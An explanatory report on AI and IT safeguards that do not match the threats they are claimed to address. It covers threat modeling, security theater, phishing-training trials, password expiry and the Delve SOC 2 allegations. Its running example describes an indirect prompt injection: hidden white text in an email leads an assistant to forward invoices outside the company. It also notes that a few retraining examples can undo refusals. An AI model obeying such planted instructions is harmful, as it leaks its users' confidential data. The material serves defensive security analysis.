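# Mismatches between deployed AI safeguards and the threats they are claimed to address

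## Threat models, safeguards and security theater

A safeguard is any measure that the makers of an AI product include to prevent or limit harm, such as a refusal, a filter, a permission or a human review. It can work as designed and still do little about the danger that led a customer to want it, because it addresses a different attacker, route of attack or kind of damage. Computer security has dealt with this problem for decades. Its main tool for finding such gaps is the threat model, a written account of what could go wrong and who could cause it. Its best-known term for measures that only look protective is security theater.

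Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant built on a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text). The managers fear that an outsider could hijack the assistant, so they turn on the content filter in Microsoft's Azure cloud service. It checks for four categories of harm: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. An outsider then emails an employee a message with a line of white text on a white background that tells the assistant to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. The filter works as designed when it lets this line through, because the line falls into none of the four categories.

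Such a line is a prompt injection, text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. Microsoft has a separate feature for it, Prompt Shields, which also covers jailbreaks, or users' own attempts to get help that a model has been trained or filtered to withhold. A hurried buyer could still assume that the default settings cover the invoice case, because Microsoft's *Default safety policies* lists "user prompt injection attacks" among the risks they aim at. That wording suggests attacks by the user, who in the invoice case is the victim.

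### The five parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies the asset to be protected, the actor who might attack it, the actor's access, the route of the attack, and the harm that would follow. In the invoice case, the asset is the contents of an employee's mailbox. The actor is a stranger whose only access is being able to send that employee a message. The route is the text of the message, which the assistant reads when it summarizes the inbox, and the harm is that the stranger gets the company's invoices. If the actor were instead a colleague with a login, the access, the likely routes and the sensible defenses would all be different.

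Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide for software teams, sets nearly the same standard. A well-written threat describes the actor, any preconditions for the attack, what the actor does, and the consequences for assets and users. The guide also tells teams to challenge their assumptions and work out what happens if those assumptions are false. One of its examples is the assumption that all authenticated users have benign intent. For the email assistant, the dangerous assumption is that it will treat incoming email only as text to read, not as instructions to follow.

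This precision addresses a complaint that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier made in *Attack Trees* (1999), that the word "security" has no meaning unless one also knows things like "Secure from whom?" Marketing phrases such as "hacker proof software" leave that out.

### How analysts build one

Most methods start from a drawing. A data flow diagram turns a plain description of the system (what it does, who uses it, what it stores) into a map of the places where trouble can enter. *Threat Modeling*, an article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues on Microsoft's practice, uses an arrow for data in motion, two parallel lines for a data store such as a file or database, a circle for a process that computes something, and a rectangle for an outside party. A dotted line marks a trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that have different privileges. In a drawing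 of the email assistant, a stranger's message crosses one trust boundary on its way into the inbox, and the assistant's outgoing mail, which can go to any address, crosses another on its way out.

Their worked example is a fictional company, Fabrikam, that collects accounting files from its sales force, analyzes them on a server and produces weekly reports. In the first diagram, data flows into an analysis database, but nobody reads it. The diagram needs to show a reader, even though the customer never mentioned one and a designer might call the matter out of scope, because anyone who can read the database can also leak it. The revised diagram also shows the salespeople's laptops simply as outside parties, because an attacker can connect to the server with any software.

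The analyst then checks each element of the drawing against six categories of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. Threats in each category violate a particular security property, and only some categories apply to each kind of element.

| Category | What the attacker does | Property it violates | Elements to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claims a false identity | Authentication | Processes, outside parties |
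| Tampering | Changes data without authority | Integrity | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Repudiation | Acts, then denies having acted | Non-repudiation | Processes, outside parties |
| Information disclosure | Obtains data meant for others | Confidentiality | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Denial of service | Crashes or overloads the system | Availability | Processes, data flows, data stores |
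| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights the attacker should not have | Authorization | Processes |

The first Fabrikam drawing has two processes, two data stores and three data flows on the server side, which makes 2 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 27 checks, not counting those for anyone outside. For example, someone could alter the sales files on their way from the laptops to the server, read them, or knock out the collection server on the last day of a quarter, when the loss would hurt most. The checks produce a list of threats, each tied to one element. The most important threat on the email assistant's list is elevation of privilege against the assistant, in which a stranger with no rights in the company acts with an employee's right to send mail.

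Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, describes this routine, "STRIDE per element", as practical for people who are not security experts, which is its main strength. Microsoft's current guide recommends it to novices for the same reason, but warns that it can miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch. Hernan and colleagues concede that nobody can yet show that components which are each immune to a threat remain immune when combined, and that threats frequently appear only then. They also admit that there is no well-established way to measure a threat model's quality. A complete-looking table of 27 answers is therefore weak evidence that the analyst found the threats that matter.

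To build an attack tree, the analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top, the ways of reaching it underneath, and the ways of achieving each of those below that. In Schneier's example, the goal is to open a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so as to open it later. Schneier calls these alternatives OR nodes. Steps that must all succeed form an AND node. For example, to overhear the combination, the attacker must listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say it aloud. For the invoices, the top of the tree might read "steal an employee's password OR inject an instruction", and injection would split into "get a message into the inbox AND have the assistant obey it".

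The analyst starts with a goal and knowledge about attackers, and ends with a set of routes to compare. If the analyst assigns a cost to every bottom node, the cost of each OR node above is that of its cheapest child, and the cost of each AND node is the sum of its children's costs. In Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, at 20,000 dollars. Suppose the owner pays that person better and the price of a bribe rises by 60,000 dollars, to 80,000. The cost of opening the safe rises by only 40,000, to 60,000, presumably because the attacker now hires thugs to make threats. Schneier invented these figures, and in a real case finding them is the hard part.

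The OR rule also explains how a strong defense can achieve nothing. Users of the email encryption program PGP used to worry about whether their keys should be 1024 or 2048 bits. Schneier points out that breaking the key was never the cheapest way to read someone's mail, since an attacker could record the victim's keystrokes or tamper with the program on the victim's hard drive. Doubling the key length makes breaking the key more expensive, but the cheapest attack costs the same as before.

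All of these methods depend on what the participants happen to remember. Catalogs of known attacks make up for some of that by letting an analyst look up documented attacks that could apply to a system's components. The best known for AI is ATLAS, from the American nonprofit research organization MITRE. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS now has monthly releases and that the latest phase of work added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, with wider coverage of agents (language models that act through tools, for example by reading mail or running code).

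MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) sorts techniques under 16 tactics, which are attacker goals such as reconnaissance, initial access or exfiltration. Fourteen of the tactics reference ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack tailored to it. Techniques also have a maturity label (feasible, demonstrated or realized), which helps a team separate emerging threats from established ones. The technique that fits the email assistant is AML.T0051.001, which MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect* describes as an adversary injecting prompts through a separate data channel, such as text from a database or website, possibly to target an unwitting user.

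The other standard list comes from OWASP, a volunteer organization for software security. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 list ranks prompt injection first, then sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (an AI system with more power to act than is safe). The other seven include supply chain risks, data poisoning and unbounded consumption. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) checked the experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents.

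A list of categories helps reveal gaps that everyone has overlooked. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) sorted 41 published defenses by the property they protect. All 41 protect integrity and 17 protect confidentiality, but none protects availability, so none covers an injected instruction that merely keeps an agent busy or stops it working. A catalog contains only attacks that somebody has documented, and it doesn't identify the attacker. The analyst still has to work out who would want the data a particular system holds, such as invoices.

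### Security theater

The term "security theater" comes from *Beyond Fear* (Schneier, 2003), a book on how to judge security measures of every kind. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) defines it as measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. Schneier's examples are mostly physical. Guards in office buildings check visitors for photo ID, though nobody has explained what the check prevents, and the National Guard troops at American airports after the attacks of September 2001 carried guns without bullets.

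*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007), an earlier essay, is more favorable to security theater. It describes a maternity ward where newborns wear radio tags that set off an alarm at the door. About 233 infants had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, with some four million births a year, or roughly one abduction per 375,000 babies. Schneier thinks the tags exist mainly to calm parents, and he approves. He argues that security is both a reality and a feeling, and that when people feel less safe than they are, a cheap measure that affects only the feeling brings it closer to the reality. Tamper-resistant packaging on medicines did the same in the 1980s, when fear of poisoning far exceeded the risk, even though a syringe can pierce the seal.

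The concession applies only when the real danger is smaller than people believe. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, a commentary on a talk by Schneier, reports an objection from the audience that if the danger later grows, people will still feel safe and underestimate it. Schneier's own essay acknowledges that security theater is usually used to make people feel safer without the hard work of making them safer. The concession doesn't cover the managers with the content filter, because their fear was reasonable and the filter eased it while leaving the mailbox as exposed as before.

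These mismatches can arise without anyone being stupid or dishonest. *Rational Astrologies and Security* (Schneier, 2025), written with John Kelsey, borrows the phrase "rational astrology" for something that people treat as though it works, for social or institutional reasons, despite little evidence that it does. A developer may find it easier to follow an outdated rule than to persuade a boss to drop it. An organization may need to show regulators, customers or a jury that it did all it could, even where no good solution exists. Such motives are hard to prove from outside, but one can usually determine whether a safeguard fits its threat without knowing them.

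For that purpose the five-step evaluation in *Beyond Fear* is more useful than the insult. Schneier (2003), in *Following the Money*, a set of conference slides, puts the steps as questions:

1. What do you want to protect?
2. Which risks does it face?
3. How far does the proposed measure reduce those risks?
4. Which new risks does the measure create?
5. What does it cost, in money and in anything else people must give up?

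The next step is to judge whether the trade-off is worth it. Lecture slides from King's College London on Schneier's method note that surprisingly many people never ask the seemingly trivial question in step one. They also note that securing an airplane, an airport and a nation against terrorism are separate problems with separate solutions. The invoice filter fails at step three. It may also do harm at step four, if the managers feel safe enough to connect the assistant to more mailboxes. According to the slides, even a good countermeasure leaves some residual risk, which somebody has to accept knowingly.

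### Claimed, addressed and tested threats

Step three is ambiguous because "those risks" can refer to three different threats, and it helps to write down all three for any safeguard. The claimed threat is the one that the seller, in public or in a contract, says the safeguard stops. The addressed threat is the one that the mechanism can affect, which can be identified from what the safeguard inspects and what it can block. The tested threat is the one that evaluators simulated to produce the evidence. It is usually described in the methods section or not written down anywhere.

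A safeguard is mismatched when the threat it addresses differs from the claimed threat in actor, route or harm. Suppose the company replaces its content filter with one that looks for jailbreaks in what employees type. The new filter addresses the wrong actor, because the attacker is a stranger and the employees are behaving well. Airport screening can address the wrong route. Schneier argues in the 2009 essay that if guards concentrate on shoes and liquids, terrorists can carry a solid explosive somewhere else. The actor and the harm are still the ones the authorities feared. The original content filter addresses the wrong harm, because it looks for offensive text while the company stands to lose confidential documents. A safeguard can have more than one of these mismatches (the jailbreak filter also checks the wrong route), and it may cover part of a claimed threat and miss the rest.

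A weak safeguard aimed at the right threat is a different problem. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) tested attacks that use a language model to reach the software around it, for example by getting it to write a destructive database command. One defense was a rule in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) requiring the model to refuse anything outside an approved scope, such as a web address missing from a list. The rule stopped the attack in all four direct scenarios on every model tested. It worked inconsistently against an indirect attack, with results that varied between vendors in ways the application's developer cannot control. Because the rule addresses the right threat, a better rule or a model that follows it more reliably might help, whereas better hate speech detection would not help the content filter stop the invoices from leaving.

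The same experiment shows how evidence can concern the wrong threat. If the researchers had run only the direct scenarios, they could have reported a perfect record, and a vendor could have quoted it to a customer worried about hidden instructions in incoming mail. The customer still wouldn't know how the safeguard performs against that threat, and finding out would require testing the same safeguard against hidden instructions.

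A partial defense can still be worth having. Microsoft's guide says that a mitigation that raises an attacker's costs, or slows the attacker until somebody notices, is much better than none. Such measures pass the test as long as the seller claims only the part of the threat they cover.

### What the main AI safeguards can affect

AI products commonly use three kinds of safeguard, which act at different places. Refusal training, one of the three, changes the model itself. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People write or collect good responses to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to imitate those responses. People then rank alternative responses, and developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score new responses. Finally, a learning algorithm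 adjusts the first model to produce responses that score higher. If the rankings favor declining dangerous requests, the model learns to decline them. It can do so only when something in the request or its context looks dangerous, so this training cannot stop a harmless-looking request with a harmful purpose.

A guardrail is a separate filter or classifier that inspects a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model itself. In Microsoft's version, when content exceeds the severity threshold for a category, the service blocks the request and returns an error that names the category. A guardrail can therefore act only on the categories it was built to recognize, and only in the text it is connected to.

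Tool permissions limit what an agent can do, whatever the model writes, because ordinary software outside the model checks each action. If the email assistant may write drafts but has no permission to send mail outside the company, the hidden instruction cannot make it send such mail, even if it fools the model completely. Steve Wilson, the founder of the OWASP list, argues in the project's announcement for assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and for putting enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do. Permissions don't help when the harm lies in the text itself, as with dangerous advice from a chatbot, because there is no action to forbid. Different threats can also need different defenses. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) found that refusals alone cleared the jailbreak findings on a set of synthetic test systems, while excessive agency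 needed the full stack of defenses.

Spelda and Stritecky doubt that red teaming can support the promises companies base on it. In red teaming, developers who have trained a model to follow human preferences attack it themselves to find what the training missed. Spelda and Stritecky argue that it is impossible to evaluate safety claims about such models without understanding the gap between what these methods can do and what companies guarantee.

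They argue that training on human rankings is unreliable because the people who rank responses are inconsistent and cannot cover every harmful capability, and because the reward model may generalize wrongly from their choices. Testing cannot rule out the failures that remain. In ordinary software, the number of possible paths through a program grows exponentially with its branches (30 independent yes-or-no branches already give more than a billion), so testers run a sample and infer the rest by assuming how errors are distributed, which they cannot check. Testers of a language model that accepts any text have the same problem. Someone who can retrain a model can also undo its refusals with fewer than 100 examples. They also argue that output filters cannot be fully reliable, because no algorithm can decide correctly in every case whether an output is harmful, but they grant that classifiers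 can make jailbreaking harder.

This is a convincing argument against guarantees. It is weaker against a modest claim, because engineers rely every day on software they have only tested on a sample of inputs, and a filter that stops most attacks of a stated kind has some value even without a proof. The argument also concerns only how well a safeguard works against the danger its makers had in mind. Even a filter that caught every hateful sentence would not stop the stranger from receiving the invoices.

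## Phishing training and password expiry

Many employers require staff to take phishing training and change their passwords every few months. Phishing emails pose as legitimate messages to get people to click a harmful link or give away a password. Researchers have tested how well both requirements serve their stated purpose, so there is data on the third of Schneier's five questions, how far a measure reduces the risk.

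### The trial at UC San Diego Health

UC San Diego Health, a large American medical center, trains its employees with an online security course once a year and fake phishing emails about once a month. Anyone who clicks on the link in one of these emails lands on a page of advice. Specialists call this embedded training, and its appeal is that the lesson comes right after the mistake.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues analyzed eight months of these campaigns from 2023, which used ten different emails, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. The data covered 19,789 employees, whom the center had randomly divided into five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page that didn't mention phishing. Two groups got a static page, one with general tips and the other with the warning signs in the email the person had just fallen for. The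 other two got an interactive question-and-answer exercise, one general and one tailored to the email. Each group received the emails in four different orders, so that a run of easy ones couldn't make one kind of training look more effective.

On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. In a statistical model that allowed for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5%, with a margin of error from 5% to about 14%. The effect is therefore probably real, but the choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of all recipients clicked on a link to reset their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. The figures for six of the ten emails show how little training changed this:

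| Subject of the fake email | Clicks in the control group | Clicks in the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrollment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Suppose an attacker sends all 19,500 or so employees an email that fools 10% of untrained people. A reduction of 1.7 percentage points would cut clicks from about 1,950 to about 1,620. That saves work if someone has to clean up after each click, but it does little to stop an attacker who needs only one way in.

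The effect is small partly because embedded training reaches only the people who click, a median of 10% in any one campaign. Many of the others fall for a later email. The share of employees who had clicked on at least one link rose from about 10% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. Those who did reach the training mostly ignored it. They closed the page at once in 37% to 51% of sessions, depending on the version, and stayed for less than a minute in more than three quarters of sessions.

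The annual course did no better. Earlier studies had found that knowledge of how to spot phishing fades within months, so Ho and colleagues reasoned that if the course taught this, people who had just taken it should click less than those who had taken it long ago. They found no significant link between clicking and time since the course. The slight trend was in the opposite direction, with the odds of a click falling by 0.2% for every 30 days that passed. This is weaker evidence than the result on embedded training, because the center requires everyone to take the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison and a benefit that never faded would not have shown up.

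Before-and-after comparisons of phishing training can easily mislead because the emails differ so much. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long program that took its baseline in January 2024, before any mandatory training, and never sent anyone the same template twice. If clicks fall below such a baseline, the training may have worked, or the later emails may have been easier to spot. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an untrained group that receives the same emails.

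*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a trial with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. Some watched lectures, some watched lectures and did interactive exercises, and a control group had no training before the test. Each then received one fake phishing email. Training had no significant effect on clicks, but 15.0% of recipients clicked on the harder emails and 7.0% on the easy ones. The title is slightly too strong, because the control group had only 462 people. If about 10% of them clicked, the margin of error on that figure alone would be nearly three percentage points either way, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in San Diego.

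### The people who finish the training

The one encouraging result in the San Diego data is that, among employees assigned to interactive training, those who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had not. A vendor could quote that figure as the effect of the training "when people take it seriously".

The center assigned employees to the exercise at random, but they chose whether to finish it, so those who finished may have been more careful to begin with. Suppose the exercise teaches nothing. Of every 100 people who click, 20 are careful and will fall for the next email 10% of the time, and the other 80 are hasty and will fall for it 20% of the time. If the careful ones finish the exercise and the hasty ones close the page, the finishers will click half as often as the rest, and the exercise will look very effective.

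Ho and colleagues have a partial answer. If careful people simply finish more training, those who finished the static page should also have clicked less later, but each additional static session completed went with about 18% higher odds of a click. However, the two kinds of training select people differently. Employees could complete the static page by pressing a button at the bottom, while the interactive exercise required them to answer every question first. In the general versions, people completed 33% of the static sessions and 16% of the interactive ones, so those who finished the exercise may well have been a more unusual group. Ho and colleagues leave the question open.

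Other data suggest that such differences between people are large. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 19,341 employees of a research university over 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Those who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. They estimate that stable differences between employees account for 85% to 90% of that persistence. The rest reflects the effect of clicking and then seeing the training page, which raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The increase was larger among people who spent at least 20 seconds on the page than among those who left within ten. Hydari and colleagues suspect that a friendly page with no consequences teaches people that clicking is safe. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so their data can't separate its effect from that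 of the click itself. But the page's design seemed to matter, since the effect nearly disappeared when the page combined an emotional appeal with clear instructions for reporting.

### Guessing the next password

Forced password changes are meant to lock out an attacker who has already learned a password, perhaps through phishing, and wants to keep using it. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) cite a 1985 US Defense Department guideline as an early example of the rule. They knew of no attempt before their own to measure whether it keeps such attackers out.

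The data came from the University of North Carolina, which made its members choose a new password every three months. The researchers obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, in the order users had chosen them. Scrambled passwords can't be read directly, so the researchers guessed passwords, scrambled each guess and looked for matches. They recovered about 31,000 passwords, which left 7,752 accounts with at least one known password and a later one to attack.

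The attack relied on people's habit of making a small change to their old password. Someone whose old password was "tar!heel1", for example, might now be using "tar!heel2". Zhang and colleagues listed 534 such changes, including replacing a 1 with a 2, doubling an exclamation mark and moving the digits to the front, and allowed up to three in a row. They trained a program on four fifths of the accounts to choose which changes to try first, then tested it on the remaining fifth. They repeated this with a different fifth each time until they had tested every account.

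An attacker who could make unlimited guesses, for instance against a stolen encrypted file, found the later password for 41% of accounts, in less than three seconds on average. On a login page that allows only a few tries, a shorter list of 50 changes broke 17% of accounts, with fewer than five guesses on average when it succeeded. The unlimited attack worked on 63% of users who had made this kind of change before. The fifth of accounts with the weakest passwords were broken most often, but the three strongest fifths were broken about twice as often as the second weakest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who have worked to invent one good password are reluctant to do it again.

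The 41% figure is probably too high for the whole university, because it excludes the accounts whose passwords were hardest to recover. If the attack had failed on all of those, the rate across all 10,374 accounts would be about 31%. However, a better list of changes would raise the rate.

Expiry does sometimes work. With five tries on a login page, the attack broke 13% of accounts, so an attacker with no better method would have lost access to the other 87%. The case against the rule therefore also depends on timing and the burden on users. Under a three-month rule, a password stolen at a random moment stays valid for about six weeks on average, which is long enough to copy a mailbox. Even a defense of expiry quoted by Zhang and colleagues concedes that it doesn't help against an attacker who does all the damage right away. The rule also makes every user change passwords four times a year,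 whether or not anyone has stolen them.

### NIST changes its advice

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, publishes password guidelines that organizations outside the government can choose to adopt. The June 2017 edition said that services "SHOULD NOT" require periodic password changes, but "SHALL" force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password (NIST, 2017). NIST explained in its FAQ that people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them. They then often make a predictable change, such as raising a number by one, which gives "a false sense of security". The study from North Carolina supports the point about predictable changes. Zhang and colleagues could not test whether expiry leads people to choose weaker passwords, because they had no comparable passwords from a system without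 expiry.

Schneier (2017) welcomed the new advice in *Changes in Password Best Practices*. He called expiry an old idea for an old way of using computers, and described such password rules as "failed attempts to fix the user".

In 2025, NIST replaced the 2017 edition with *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, which turns the advice against periodic password changes into a prohibition. Services "SHALL NOT" require them, according to NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, but must still force a change after a compromise. The other rules are meant to prevent guessing. A password used as the only protection must have at least 15 characters, and services must reject common or leaked passwords and limit failed attempts. None of these rules helps when a user types the password into a fake website, and passwords are not phishing-resistant, according to the same document.

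Practice has changed more slowly. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security dropped password expiry from its recommendations in 2020. Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023) then surveyed German companies three times for *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies*. In the last survey, 45% of the 80 participants said their companies still used expiry. The researchers had recruited these participants through the office's newsletter, so the share may be higher among companies that don't follow its advice. In the United States, Hickford (2024) told NIST in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration* that many security professionals still believed it recommended expiry. He asked for a plain sentence saying that passwords shall not expire, but NIST didn't add one.

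### Why the rules survive

Some organizations are required to train their staff. Rozema and Davis note that the American health privacy law HIPAA requires security training, and that the European Union's data protection law and the payment card industry's standard encourage or require something similar. The US health department also recommends monthly fake phishing campaigns to medium and large healthcare organizations. Ho and colleagues cite insurance guidelines as another reason organizations train their staff. Outside pressure also helps keep password expiry in use. The German participants gave two main reasons for it, that it increases security and that some stakeholders still demand it.

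Such requirements can even make it harder to test whether they work. The control group at the financial firm was so small because most employees had to complete their annual training on time, and the firm gave the control group the same training afterwards.

Course completion is also much easier to measure than protection. On average, 83.7% of employees at UC San Diego Health were up to date with the annual course when a fake email arrived. A manager can report that number and an auditor can check it, but up-to-date employees clicked about as often as those who were overdue. To learn whether the course protects anyone, the center would need an untrained group and months of data, and it might find that the course doesn't work.

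Avoiding blame is another motive for keeping these measures. An administrator who abolishes password expiry and then suffers a break-in has to defend the decision, whereas keeping the rule is normal practice. Schneier and Kelsey call behavior with this kind of motive rational astrology. Training can also shift the blame onto whoever clicked. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, the security team wanted stiffer penalties for people who clicked repeatedly, although the study's analysis suggests that better technical protection would suit those employees more.

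### What defenders of training can say

The strongest argument for phishing training is that it should be judged by reports rather than clicks. If one employee reports a suspicious email quickly, the security team can block it for everyone else, so training that increases reports could be useful even if it hardly reduces clicks. The San Diego trial doesn't show whether this happens, because employees there had several ways to report a message and Ho and colleagues didn't study reporting.

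Reporting seems useful. At the financial firm, Rozema and Davis compared the timing of reports and clicks for each fake email within each group. In 36% to 55% of these comparisons, somebody reported the email before anyone else clicked on it. It is much less clear that training increases reporting. An earlier poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), said that interactive training had raised reporting by 37% among about 4,000 participants. In their larger trial, training had no significant effect on how often or how early people reported emails. At a university where employees reported 5.6% of fake emails, Hydari and colleagues found that reporting rose by about 0.8 percentage points after employees clicked on a fake email and were shown a training page. That is a real gain, but an organization might achieve as much with a more prominent report button.

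The legal argument for training is stronger. A hospital that stopped training its staff would break the law, and avoiding a penalty is a good reason to run a course. But a course run for that reason protects the hospital from its regulator, and the cheapest course that satisfies the law does that as well as an expensive one. Money for stopping phishing should go elsewhere. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* recommends two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, and password managers, which fill in a password only on the correct website, even when the employee has been fooled by a fake one.

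### The three threats for each rule

Phishing training is claimed to protect against an outsider who uses email to trick an employee into clicking a link or giving up a password. It addresses that same outsider, route and harm, so it is a weak safeguard rather than a mismatched one. Embedded training can affect only employees who click and then read the training page. Much of the early evidence in its favor came from laboratories, where volunteers took quizzes or sorted emails and sometimes spent 15 minutes on the material. Later trials tested busy employees at their own desks, and most of the benefit disappeared. Even these trials counted clicks rather than stolen passwords, and in San Diego the security team had set the mail filter to let the fake emails through.

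Careful defenders of password expiry claim only that it cuts off an outsider who has learned a password and wants to keep using it. It does this only if the outsider is still active when the password changes, has no other way in and can't guess the new one. For decades nobody seems to have tested even this limited claim, until Zhang and colleagues simulated an attacker who guesses the new password from the old one. A company that keeps the rule "to increase security" in general claims far more, including protection from a thief who steals all the email within hours of learning the password. The rule doesn't address that threat, because changing the password weeks later can't undo the theft.

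## SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

A company that buys software usually can't inspect the seller's security, so it asks for a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm issues the report after checking whether the seller does what it says it does. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). No law requires a SOC 2 report, but many large American customers won't sign a contract without one.

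The seller first describes its system, including the product, the suppliers it depends on and the measures that protect it. It then lists its controls, the specific measures it wants checked, such as closing a departing employee's accounts within a day. The controls have to satisfy the AICPA's general criteria, which fall into five categories. Security is the default, and availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. The auditor, who must be independent of the seller, designs a test for each control, examines evidence such as access logs, and records the result. The finished report contains the auditor's opinion, a signed statement from the seller's management, the system description, and the controls with their tests and results.

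A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over an observation period of several months. For the departing employees, a Type I auditor would check that the procedure exists, while a Type II auditor would take a list of people who left during the period and look up when their accounts closed. Both auditors judge the seller against its own list of promises. The Complex Systems podcast episode *Delve into compliance theatre* describes the audit as checking that a company does what it has attested to doing.

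### What a sound report leaves out

The security criteria require a seller to identify risks to its own objectives, which include its commitments to customers. They don't require anyone to ask a particular buyer which attackers it is worried about. Suppose the managers with the email assistant ask its maker for a Type II report and receive one with no problems noted. The auditor has confirmed that the maker runs background checks, encrypts its databases, reviews who has access to them and has a plan for incidents. A stranger could still hide an instruction in an email and get the assistant to forward the invoices using the employee's own permissions, without any of these controls failing.

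Those controls address an intruder or a dishonest employee who reaches customer data through the maker's accounts, servers or laptops. The auditor tests whether the controls operated, which doesn't require simulating an attack. The claimed threat is often much vaguer. A SOC 2 badge on a sales page suggests that the product is secure, and a buyer may take that to include protection against hidden instructions. In that case, the buyer expects protection against a route to the data that the controls don't cover, and a stricter audit of the same controls wouldn't fix the mismatch. The maker could add a control against prompt injection and have the auditor test it, but the buyer would have to read the list of controls to find out whether the maker had done so.

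### The leaked drafts

Delve, a startup that Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded in 2023, sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2 and similar audits. It promised to use AI to do in days what used to take months, and it raised $32 million in July 2025. That December, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of its customers, claiming that a spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports had been publicly accessible and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik wrote to customers that human error had exposed the spreadsheet, but that the claims about the reports were false.

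The full accusation appeared on March 19, 2026, when DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the startup wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without checking anything. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone who worked for a Delve customer and compared notes with people at other customers. The author isn't a neutral witness, and admits that their employer had adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate.

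The leak contained 494 draft SOC 2 reports, and DeepDelver found the same sentence about scanning devices in 493 of them. This is good evidence that the reports shared a template, but weak evidence of fraud, because the sentence comes from the description of the company and small software firms often protect their laptops in the same way.

The test results are much harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, they were identical in all 259 of the Type II drafts. Every draft said that the auditor could not test whether the company deletes the data of departing customers, because no customer had left during the engagement. If each company had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, independently of the others, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.99^259, or about 7%. If each had a 90% chance, which is still generous for a startup, it would be about one in 700 billion.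 Every draft also said that nobody's role had changed significantly. The drafts said that cyberattack insurance could not be tested because no cyber incidents had occurred, although an auditor can look at an insurance policy at any time.

DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's opinion and test results, although the customer had not yet supplied a description, a network diagram or a signature. One draft, apparently made by somebody trying out the system, was for a company called "g".

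An auditor could have tested everything later and corrected the draft. DeepDelver therefore compared drafts with final reports, including those of Ziina and the AI startup Cluely, and reported that only the auditor's digital signature differed. That makes later corrections unlikely, at least for those companies. But an auditor who tested everything and found no problems might also have left the text unchanged, so the matching text doesn't prove that nobody did any testing. The auditors' working papers would be better evidence of whether they did.

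### Delve's answer

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied the accusation within days. Delve said it collects a customer's information, gives auditors access to it and provides a draft report for the customer to edit. It said licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Delve attributed the shared wording to standard sets of controls and to templates that the auditors supplied. It said its ready-made board minutes and policies were starting points for customers to revise, not fake evidence.

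Standard templates explain why hundreds of companies would have the same controls, and perhaps much of the same description. They don't explain identical test results, which should depend on what happened at each company. Delve and DeepDelver both say the draft came before the auditors' tests. But in its account, Delve doesn't say whether the draft already contained the results, which is the most important point.

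In April, Kaushik conceded in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards and had halted any automation that interacted with audit workflows. He thereby acknowledged problems with some auditors and that software had played some part in the audits. He did not say that Delve had fabricated evidence or written auditors' conclusions, and he continued to deny the accusations.

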